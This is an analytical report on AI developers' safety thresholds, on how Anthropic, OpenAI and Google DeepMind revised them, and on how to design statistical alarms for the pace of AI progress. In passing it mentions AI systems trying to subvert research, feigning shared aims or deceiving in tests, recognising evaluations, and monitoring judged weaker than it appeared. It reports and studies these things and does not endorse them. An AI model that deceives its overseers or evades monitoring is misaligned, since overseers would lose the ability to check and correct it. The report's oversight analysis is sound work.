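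A resolution rule would prevent this. It specifies the measure, the edition, the date, who decides, and what happens if the measure is discontinued. "METR will report a 50 per cent horizon above 100 hours for a public model by the end of 2027, on its November 2026 task set" is close to such a rule. OpenAI's expectation of "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 is not, because almost any impressive result could count.

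Forecasts are easy to make, but a surprise may mean either that AI changed unexpectedly fast or that the forecast was poor. Collecting forecasts from many people with a record of accuracy would help to show which.

### How the candidates compare

The ratings in this table are rough judgements. "Relevance to harm" means how directly a change in the measure would indicate that AI could do more damage.

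| Candidate | Stability | Cost | Relevance to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed test | Low, since it saturates and leaks | High to write, low to run | High if the questions concern dangerous tasks |
| Time horizon | Medium, while people will still work without AI | High, with paid experts and weeks of work per model | Medium to high, since it includes cybersecurity and AI research |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Medium, if each edition is archived | Low, since it reuses other tests | Medium, since it measures general ability |
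| Prediction loss | High, if the text and scoring stay fixed | Low for developers, but outsiders need access | Low, since it omits reinforcement learning |
| Retained models | High, if they still run | Medium | Depends on the test |
| Recorded forecasts | High, if the measure survives | Low | Depends on the question |

Loss and the indices are the two most stable measures of ability, and each can show changes that the other doesn't. Loss would not have shown the arrival of reasoning models, and the indices did not show whatever happened to OpenAI's pretraining in 2026. Tracking both takes little effort, but somebody would have to decide in advance how to interpret a disagreement between them.

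A small set of secret, dangerous tasks is probably the most direct measure of AI's capacity for harm, even though it will saturate. Its makers could keep it useful for longer by testing several retained models on each new edition, including some that scored poorly on the previous one. They could also record how long experts take to do the tasks without AI. This is urgent because experts are getting used to working with AI, whereas a company can store old models for decades.

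## Have AI developers' preset thresholds held?

Some thresholds have held, but the most demanding ones have not. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards when they could no longer rule out that their models would help someone make a biological weapon. But they also loosened several commitments as models approached the thresholds, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop developing AI if its safeguards fell behind. In November 2026 Anthropic declared that it had crossed a threshold for the speed of AI research, but under its current policy, crossing that threshold does not by itself require a pause.

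### What the companies promise

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has four capability thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education make a weapon that could cause a catastrophe. It crosses the higher one if it can stand in for the few experts able to develop a new kind of such weapon. Another covers AI systems with enough access and independence to carry out serious sabotage. The last covers the automation of research, especially AI research.

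OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025, and in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI's ability to improve itself. In each area, it calls for safeguards before release at the High level, and during development as well at the Critical level.

Google DeepMind first published its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024 and revised it twice in 2025. It calls its thresholds critical capability levels. It also uses alert thresholds, which are easier to reach and should give warning before a model reaches a critical capability level.

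A nurse can check whether a patient's NEWS2 score has reached 5, but no instrument measures whether a model can "significantly help" someone build a weapon. The company has to choose the tests, run them and interpret the results.

### Testing again after a set amount of progress

The early policies did contain some numbers for how much a model's effective compute could grow before new tests were due. Effective compute is the computing power used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods, so tripling both raises it ninefold. Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, required new tests after every fourfold increase, or every three months. OpenAI's first framework, later that year, set the multiple at two, and Google DeepMind's aimed for six.

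The fourfold trigger is a step alarm. It compares each model with the last one tested and requires another test once effective compute has grown fourfold. Tests therefore become more frequent when progress speeds up, which wouldn't happen on a fixed schedule. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a test is due about every seven and a half months. If it grows 81-fold, which is two years of growth at the earlier rate, a test is due about every four months.

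Anthropic's first policy also had a sixfold buffer. The tests had to raise the alarm while a model had at most a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. If a model narrowly avoided the alarm, its effective compute could grow fourfold before the next test and still be below the danger level.

Anthropic removed the buffer in October 2024, explaining that the science of testing could not yet show how large it should be. It kept the fourfold trigger but extended the time limit to six months. In its log of revisions, Anthropic (2026) admits that it had finished its latest tests three days late and had not designed the tests in one area to provide the buffer. It argues that the three-month limit made teams test often instead of thoroughly. That may be right, but the company relaxed both rules soon after failing to meet them.

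Anthropic's current policy has no compute multiple. The company must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and a separate analysis whenever it releases a model it considers "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. OpenAI's 2025 framework also dropped the twofold trigger.

### Twice as fast as when?

All three companies also have a threshold for the speed of AI research. They worry that if AI speeds up its own development, other dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone has prepared for them.

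OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement includes a sustained period in which each new generation of models takes a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. In February 2025, Google DeepMind gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate as an example of its threshold, but its September version refers only to historical rates.

Anthropic made a similar change. In February 2026 its threshold was for AI to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Under the current version, which names no years, Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed significantly to research. Automation must also plausibly explain much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still faster acceleration. Alternatively, a model could cross the threshold by being able to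 replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

The new reference is in the past, so it is fixed in principle, but somebody has to decide when AI's contribution became significant. Suppose progress ran at 1 unit a year from 2018 to 2024, 1.5 in 2025 and 2.4 in 2026. Under the old wording, the 2026 pace is 2.4 times the reference, which is over the threshold. If 2025 counts as a year without significant help from AI, the 2026 pace is only 1.6 times the new reference. Anthropic said in August 2026 that it was fairly confident the actual speed-up in 2025 came from factors other than AI, as Zinner reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026).

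Anthropic narrowed the threshold further in July 2026, so that it now requires overall progress to accelerate. If discoveries became so much harder that progress would have halved without AI, and AI kept it at the old pace, AI would have doubled the speed of research, but this would no longer count. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold is meant to catch the start of a runaway acceleration, and progress in this case might just continue at the same pace. It acknowledges in the changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

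### How the commitments changed

| Date and company | Main changes | Direction | State of the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024, Anthropic | Removed the buffer, turned the threshold for self-replication into a prompt for more tests and added one for AI research | Mixed | Anthropic thought none had reached a harmful threshold |
| March 2025, Anthropic | Added a weapons threshold for state programmes, split the AI research threshold in two and dropped a promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Mixed | Anthropic thought its next model might need stronger safeguards |
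| April 2025, OpenAI | Stopped tracking persuasion and added a clause about competitors | Mostly looser | OpenAI had said its models were close to its biology threshold |
| May 2025, Anthropic | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the people its security must stop | Looser | Eight days before the release of Claude Opus 4, which needed that security |
| September 2025, Google DeepMind | Added a threshold for harmful manipulation and removed the years from its research-speed threshold | Mixed | A model had reached an alert threshold for weapons in August |
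| February 2026, Anthropic | Dropped the promise to pause and added Risk Reports | Looser, with more disclosure | Two weeks after Anthropic said its research threshold was becoming hard to rule out |
| July 2026, Anthropic | Narrowed the research-speed threshold | Looser | Outside reviewers think models may have crossed it by 15 July |

The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't show that the companies loosened their thresholds to avoid crossing them, because people also learn most about a threshold's faults when they have to apply it. Anthropic said it excluded insiders because the main danger came from large numbers of users getting round a model's safeguards, not from the few employees who could steal it.

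Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI, which had promised not to release any model above "medium risk", would now release "high risk" models with suitable precautions. Part of this change was relabelling, because OpenAI used to rate a model's risk after safeguards and now rates its abilities before them. A High model with good safeguards might have counted as medium under the old framework.

The clause about competitors was a bigger change. According to Fortune, OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said that before relaxing its requirements, it would confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the danger.

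One critic, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the new structure more sensible and welcomed its attention to models that OpenAI uses internally. But the critic didn't consider the framework much of a commitment, because it did not specify how sure the company must be that its safeguards work. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that the framework covers only dangers that somebody has already named and can measure.

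Anthropic's original policy went further than OpenAI's current one by committing the company to pause if a model was about to reach the next level before adequate safeguards were ready, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

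The February 2026 version replaced this promise with two lists. One covers the safeguards Anthropic plans to have whatever other companies do, and the other covers stricter safeguards that it recommends for the whole industry but won't promise to adopt alone. An executive quoted by Semafor said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argues that if only careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace of AI development.

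Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it clearly leads its rivals and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when all its closest rivals can make such an argument and its own safeguards are weaker than theirs. Neither promise covers a close race in which nobody has good safeguards, which is when a pause would hurt the company most and might help everyone else most.

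Critics called the change a broken promise, and some recalled Anthropic employees telling them to treat the old policy as a firm commitment. Supporters replied that the policy had always allowed for revision if rivals did not make similar commitments, and that rigid promises had been a mistake.

Anthropic publishes the old versions of its policy and its reasons for each revision, so anyone can see what it changed. By the standards of the fisheries and climate examples, the weakness is that the company decides on its own changes. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose them, and the board approves them after consulting a trust set up to oversee the company's mission.

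### When tests stop giving an answer

The thresholds for biological weapons have worked best. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger security and filters against dangerous requests because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, although it had not established that it had. In July OpenAI likewise treated ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology without definite proof, and in August Google DeepMind took similar precautions with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think.

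A company that adds safeguards whenever a test can't rule out danger accepts more false alarms in order to miss fewer dangerous models. It is also less tempted to dispute the evidence, because it can add the safeguards without admitting that its model is dangerous.

The safeguards can still fail. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's second Risk Report, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its filters.

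Anthropic was less cautious about its higher weapons threshold. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company judged "with some uncertainty" that the model fell short of the threshold, and released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as the previous version. This may have made little practical difference, because at the higher threshold the company plans to apply protections of much the same strength to more kinds of request.

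The threshold for AI research has proved harder to judge. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, but said that ruling this out required more subjective assessments than it would like. As a precaution, it had already promised a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

One of those subjective assessments was a survey of Anthropic's staff. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February Risk Report and thought the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". The report concluded that the risk from automated research was very low. METR accepted this conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, but would probably have rejected it on the report's evidence alone.

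Staff may misjudge how much AI helps them. In a thread by the forum user wunan, a commenter says that heavy users surveyed for an Anthropic system card reported a median speed-up of two times and a mean of more than three. The commenter doubts that the real effect was so large. Developers in METR's 2025 trial believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but it had slowed them down. A survey also relies on staff remembering how fast they worked without AI, and recalibration distorts that kind of memory.

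By August 2026, Anthropic's best tests based on research tasks had saturated too. The company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before.

### Anthropic declares a threshold crossed

Anthropic made the declaration in a document for investors as it prepared to sell shares to the public. In its first prospectus, on 26 October 2026, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its research until after it had happened. In the amended prospectus, on 2 November, it added that this had already occurred and warned that it "may imminently meet" the research-speed threshold.

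On 10 November Anthropic filed another version, stating that it had met the threshold. It based this decision on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of existing ones. The day before, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had judged, though it was uncertain, that this model did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns where the company's research is heading. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, instead accused Anthropic of gaslighting its readers about automated research.

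The alarm may have gone off late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that models had crossed the threshold by 15 July. Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, but METR calculated from figures in the private version of the report that it was only just below, at 1.97. However, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that models had not crossed the threshold by then.

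Cotra (2026) argued on 6 November, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, that the threshold had been crossed. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its investigation. According to Mowshowitz, METR's central estimate was that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. Because the range includes values on both sides of 2, nobody can tell from the estimate alone whether the true figure is above or below 2. Cotra gives the reference period as the twelve months before October 2025, whereas Mowshowitz gives it as March 2024 to October 2025.

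Doubling the speed of progress also requires much more than doubling the speed of the staff. In an example in Anthropic's policy, effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, threefold from more computing power and threefold from better methods. Doubling the speed would mean two years of growth in one, or 81-fold. If computing power still grew threefold, better methods would have to contribute 27-fold, which is three normal years of improvement in one.

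Cotra assumes that methods must improve two to three times as fast, and that researchers' work and computing power for experiments matter equally. The amount of work must then rise by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. Because new ideas also get harder to find, Cotra roughly estimates that Anthropic's researchers must now be working about ten times as fast. Staff have informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times.

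An alarm set at a doubling of researchers' speed would therefore have gone off much earlier, if anyone could measure that speed reliably. Anthropic writes in its policy that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible, but it hasn't added any.

Relying on expectations helps with the delay, because an acceleration shows up in test scores only after the research has been done. But it also makes the decision harder to check. Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected, and its redactions kept METR from publishing forecasts for those models.

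The planned response has four main parts: ambitious research on security, comprehensive records of AI development that AI can search for suspicious behaviour, systematic checks of the models' alignment, and internal attacks on the company's own safeguards that find more weaknesses than outside bounty hunters do. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company completed a goal of this last kind, for its biological weapons filters, on 6 October. In its filing, the company said it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold.

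Anthropic must also get a full external review if a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the research threshold. It is unclear whether this duty applies yet, because the November decision was about expected progress and Anthropic did not place Mythos 5.2 above the threshold.

### What outside reviewers could see

METR has reviewed Anthropic's claims several times, with different degrees of access. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions at its request.

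Their best guess in October was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low as of July 2026. But they thought the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, not because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

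The argument that a model is safe because its abilities are limited gets weaker with each more capable model. This makes a preset threshold more important, because someone has to notice when the argument no longer holds.

Anthropic gave METR far more internal data and access to staff for the AI research assessment published in November. Readers got a second opinion from METR, which had less to gain than Anthropic, but they can't check it themselves because of the redactions.

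### What the law fixes

None of the main laws sets a level of AI capability at which a company must stop. The laws set numerical cutoffs for which companies or models they cover, and mostly leave capability thresholds to the developers.

| Rule | Who or what it covers | Main requirement | Who sets the capability thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Test for serious risks, reduce them and report incidents | Developers, within an official code of practice |
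| California's SB 53 | Developers with revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a safety framework and report incidents within 15 days | Developers |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours | Developers |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, with yearly independent audits from 2028 | Developers |
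| White House accord | Six companies that agreed to it | Form safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 | Developers, so far |

The EU's figure is the closest these laws come to a preset threshold for a model. It is fixed and fairly easy to check, but it measures computing power rather than ability. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, a model that needed 10²⁵ operations to train in 2023 could be matched in 2026 with about a twenty-seventh as many, well below the EU's figure. The largest developers remain covered because they use far more computing power than the figure specifies. The European Commission can also change the figure or designate a model below it.

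California's law makes it harder to loosen a threshold quietly. A large developer must describe how it sets and assesses its thresholds, and publish any important change with a justification within 30 days. It may not make false claims about whether it follows its own framework, and a violation can cost up to $1 million. But the law would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause, because the company published the change and explained it.

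Outside rules can still affect what a company tracks. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in 2025 and said it would deal with such risks through its terms of use. A year later, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to meet the EU's code of practice, included risk tiers for harmful manipulation.

An audit's value depends on what the auditor may question. Anthropic already promises a yearly outside check of whether it followed its own procedures, but the check doesn't cover whether the results were safe. A developer could pass such an audit even if its threshold were much too high.

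The White House accord is voluntary. Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors.

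## What would an alarm for AI progress have to specify?

An alarm for AI progress would have to specify a dated reference, a rule for comparing new models with it, and who must do what when the alarm goes off. Most proposals so far specify only some of these. METR's published figures are good enough to design a cumulative alarm that would take about ten months to detect a change in doubling time from seven months to four. It would be less trustworthy than an alarm for patients or fish, partly because nobody could check how often it gives false alarms.

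### Tripwires

Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea behind the AI companies' safety policies, gives its general form in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024): if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay the model if they aren't. Capability X is the tripwire. His main example of a tripwire capability is a model whose advice could give someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months a substantial chance (say 10 per cent) of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon.

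People who expect such a model soon and people who never expect one can both accept this commitment, because the second group thinks it will require little more than some testing. Tests are usually easier than the real task, so Karnofsky wants developers to leave a buffer by acting when a model seems to be getting close.

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes six tripwires and some criteria for choosing them. The capability should carry a real chance of enormous damage, such as losses above $100 billion. The safeguards against it should also be hard to prepare, since developers can adopt easy ones now. Each tripwire needs a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice. For weapons, the model might have to guide an amateur through a harmless laboratory task that is as difficult as making the weapon. A model that passes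 might still be safe, but no practical test would be left to show it, so the developer should assume it may be dangerous.

One of the six comes close to an alarm for progress itself. AI would cross it by doing the work of a top company's main research teams at a similar cost, or by making progress dramatically faster than in 2022–2024. Karnofsky chose those years because progress was already fast and the data are good. (He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.)

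### How much risk is too much?

A tripwire describes what a model can do, whereas a risk threshold states how likely and how severe a harm may be before it is unacceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples from other industries. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should be no more than 1 in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

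Nobody can estimate the risks of AI that precisely. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions about particular models.

Setting the acceptable risk in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it took was fine. But it also gives the company a reason to underestimate the risk. One remedy is to have separate assessors judge each step towards a harm, so that none controls the final figure. Small biases in their estimates would still multiply. If an attack has five steps, each with a 50 per cent chance of success, the whole attack has about a 3 per cent chance, but assessors who each estimated 40 per cent would put it at about 1 per cent.

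### Who would keep watch?

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) concludes that the field has no real-time indicators to warn of rapid gains in AI's abilities. Several proposals try to fill that gap. One of them, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), lists 14 measures, including how researchers spend their time, how much of the research budget goes to computing, and how often AI systems try to subvert the research. It suggests reading the measures together, because it is more worrying if AI takes part in more high-stakes decisions while defects in its work become more common than if only one of these changes occurs. Governments could collect the sensitive figures in confidence, perhaps as totals for the whole industry.

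Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) go further in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, whose 22 authors include people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They ask governments to consider compulsory reports, independent auditors based inside AI companies, and limits on how much capabilities may grow in a given period. They want governments to prepare their responses beforehand, because progress could outpace normal policymaking. *The Closing Window* (2026) also proposes reports on hardware stockpiles, protection for whistleblowers and tracking of AI progress in other countries.

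The existing bodies are slower or have less power. A United Nations (2026) scientific panel published a preliminary report in July 2026 and plans its first full one for 2027. If time horizons double every four months, they grow eightfold between yearly reports. The Oman Observer opinion piece *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* calls for a US council of AI company experts and security officials to meet weekly and review incidents, near misses and new capabilities. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) announced regular, industry-wide public assessments of the risk that people lose control of AI. METR is probably the closest thing to an independent tracker, but it relies on companies for much of its information.

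The Federation of American Scientists divides the work among finders who notice a dangerous capability, coordinators who sort the reports and pass them on, and defenders who can act on them. This would help with the problem in Israel in 1973, when a junior officer's superior did not pass on his warning.

### What could go wrong with a threshold?

People who name a threshold early may pick the wrong danger. Karnofsky accepts that today's tripwires may later seem irrelevant. He also thinks tripwires suit sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents, which is a serious limitation if the worry is gradual change.

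Early wording can also be too vague. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) discusses a red line that scientists proposed in 2024, under which no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. It remains unclear what counts as meaningful approval, and an engineer who approves hundreds of AI-written changes a day without reading them might satisfy the wording. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) proposes adding earlier markers on the way to each tripwire. These could give more warning, but only of dangers somebody has already named, whereas an alarm on the pace of progress doesn't require anyone to name the danger.

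Developers can game public tests. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR had only 14 tasks lasting between one and four hours, the range that mattered most in 2025, and that their topics were public. A developer could raise its score by training on those topics, perhaps without intending to.

An alarm may also change nothing. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines commitments people would have written in 2020, such as a promise to pause if AI appeared deceptive or pretended to share its developers' aims. It argues that models have since met, or nearly met, every condition on its list, so developers should pause. One reply is that deception in a laboratory test has turned out to be less dangerous than people would have assumed in 2020. That may be true, but people whose standards had drifted would say the same. Nobody can settle the matter by checking what people promised in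 2020, because the promises are imaginary.

### A worked alarm

An alarm could use as its fixed reference METR's March 2025 estimate that the time horizon, the length of task an AI agent completes with a 50% success rate, doubles every seven months. If the doubling time fell to four months, the horizon after a year would be 8 times its starting value instead of 3.3 times, or about 2.4 times the projection.

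METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that the choice of tasks often makes a time horizon uncertain by a factor of 2 in both directions. After six months the gap is a factor of 1.6, well within the error in a single measurement, and even after a year it is only slightly larger than that error.

Rounding also matters. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives more exact figures of 196 days for the long-run trend and 131 days for the trend since 2023. With these figures, the two trends differ by a factor of 1.9 after a year, which is within the error. The reference should therefore be a number of days, stored with the data and code that produced it.

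If the factor of 2 is a 95 per cent interval, the standard deviation is about half a doubling. Suppose the tracker tests the best public model every two months and uses a CUSUM with a slack of 0.5 and a limit of 3. Without noise, the results are:

| Month | Horizon divided by projection | Departure (standard deviations) | Score (limit 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
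| 6 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 4.0, alarm |
| 12 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 6.1 |

If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the alarm has a more than 90 per cent chance of firing within a year. If the pace has not changed, it fires falsely about once in 118 readings, or roughly every 20 years.

### Why not wait for a big jump?

A step alarm would compare each model with the one tested two months earlier. The horizon grows by 41 per cent between tests at the new pace, up from 22 per cent at the old one. But the standard deviation of the difference between two readings is a factor of about 1.6. A step alarm with the same false-alarm rate as the CUSUM would have only about a 2 per cent chance of firing at each test, and would take about nine years on average to detect the change.

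An alarm could also fire for the wrong reason. METR estimated a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and later one of about 12 hours, more than double, for Opus 4.6. When METR left out the public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models' horizons changed by only 5 to 10 per cent. A step alarm set at a doubling would have fired on the full set of tasks but not on the private ones. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the high scores are legitimate; a handful of tasks happened to suit the model.

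An alarm based on the trend in recent models does better, but it can take months to confirm a change. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* notes that METR's original report in March 2025 already suggested that horizons had begun doubling every three to five months in 2024. That suggestion was based on six models, and METR confirmed a speed-up only in January 2026, using a larger set of tasks.

A level alarm with the same projection and false-alarm rate as the CUSUM would do nearly as well, firing in month 12 instead of month 10. Most of the benefit comes from the fixed reference, as with the noise-free drift described earlier.

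### Errors that add up

The errors aren't independent, which weakens this calculation. Every model takes mostly the same tasks, so a fault in the tasks affects successive readings.

Inaccurate estimates of how long tasks take humans are one such fault. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. It probably overestimates how long many of the longest tasks take, which would inflate the horizons of the best models. Correcting this might lower those horizons by about 30 per cent, though METR can't rule out anything from 0 to 60 per cent. A fall of 30 per cent is slightly more than one standard deviation. If this bias affected the horizons of new models but not the reference, the CUSUM would fire at the sixth reading, after 12 months, even if the pace of progress had not changed. The family doctors with many nursing-home patients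 set off their alarm in much the same way.

The reference is also uncertain. METR's 95 per cent interval for the long-run doubling time runs from 162 to 223 days. If the true doubling time had always been 162 days, the alarm would fire after 18 months even though progress had not sped up. The designer could project from 162 days instead of seven months, but would detect the real acceleration in month 14 instead of month 10.

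In METR's figures, whether an alarm goes off can depend on which tasks and models are counted. Suppose a projection starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and counts three later record-holders that METR measured on both its old and new tasks (o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5). By November 2025 the score is 2.8 on the old tasks, just below the alarm's limit, and 4.4 on the new ones, which is above it. Counting every model that briefly held the record on the old tasks would raise 2.8 to 3.2 and set off the alarm. The rule therefore has to state which models count, and how often, before anyone sees the results.

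### Archive, overlap and rebaselining

An organisation that neither develops AI nor writes the tests should keep the archive. It would store the tasks, human completion times, software and result of every run, and have the right to run old models again. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, it retested only 14 of 33 models, partly because some were no longer available. It had tested two others on the new tasks with its old software before their developers withdrew them. Requiring developers to keep models available for retesting would reduce the pressure to test them before they are withdrawn.

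The tracker needs to run old and new tests side by side on several models, because no single factor converts results from one to the other. On the new tasks, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent. That rise alone equals about six months of the acceleration in the worked example. The tracker should give each set of tasks its own reference, calculated from the same old models, and never join the two series. It also has to start early, because a model with a two-hour horizon would reach 16 hours in a year at the new pace, and METR considers its measurements above that level unreliable.

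A panel with no stake in the result should decide whether to reset a reference. It could correct a fault in the tasks or the arithmetic, but could not reset the reference because progress has sped up, and it would have to publish its reasons before the next reading. Once the alarm has fired and the change is confirmed, the panel could start a second alarm with a four-month reference, but should leave the first one on.

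### What should happen when it fires?

Fast progress alone doesn't show that a model is dangerous, so an alarm on pace should first bring forward tests and safeguards. A pause should also require evidence about a dangerous capability. One possible response rule is:

| Signal | Who acts | Deadline | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score passes 2 | The tracker | Two weeks | Repeats the tests and looks for leaks and errors |
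| Score passes 3 | Companies and outside auditors | Six weeks | Companies provide results for unreleased models, and auditors publish a verdict |
| A different measure agrees | The regulator | One month | Requires tests before companies use new models internally |
| A model is also near a tripwire | The regulator | At once | Stops further scaling until the safeguards work |

The last two steps would need new legal powers in most countries. Koessler and colleagues suggest similar intermediate responses, such as running extra tests or notifying the board or the regulator.

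The second measure should have different faults from the first. Epoch AI looks for acceleration in four measures by checking how well different trend lines predict results that weren't used to fit them. Two METR researchers have looked for acceleration in public records of discoveries in mathematics, algorithms and computer security, which don't depend on METR's tasks.

A limit of 2 would give a false alarm about every six or seven years, which seems acceptable if the result is two weeks of retesting. A limit of 3 would give a false alarm every 20 years. If true accelerations came once a decade, two in three alarms at that limit would be real, which is enough to justify an audit but not a long pause.

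### Where patients and fish are different

An alarm for AI progress would be hard to test because AI progress has one history and no control group. Companies share methods, hardware and sometimes staff, so they aren't separate trials. Hospital researchers, by contrast, can compare thousands of patients with and without an alarm, and the salmon researchers had 18 populations. The rate of one false alarm in 20 years comes from a formula, and nobody will have the 20 quiet years needed to check it. An alarm that led people to prevent harm might also look false afterwards, as it can on a hospital ward.

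The quantity has no agreed unit either. A tonne of cod is the same amount whether the stock is large or small, but going from a one-hour horizon to a two-hour one may be a much larger or smaller advance than going from eight hours to 16. Nobody knows how much more harm either change makes possible.

AI companies influence what gets measured because they decide what to train for, which results to share and how much access to give. Some of their models can also recognise a test. According to MIRI's *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), tests can show that a model has at least a certain level of ability, but not that it has no more. For these reasons, an alarm that hasn't gone off is only weak evidence that models lack the ability it tests for.

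An alarm may also lack data on the most advanced models. METR's public record covers only some released models. In May 2026, it had no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. Chan, Winter and colleagues point out that when companies have systems that automate AI research, they use them internally first. If the best internal model is six months ahead of the best public one, and horizons double every four months, the internal model's horizon is 2.8 times as long. The alarm in the worked example would then fire 16 months after the pace changed inside the company, instead of ten.
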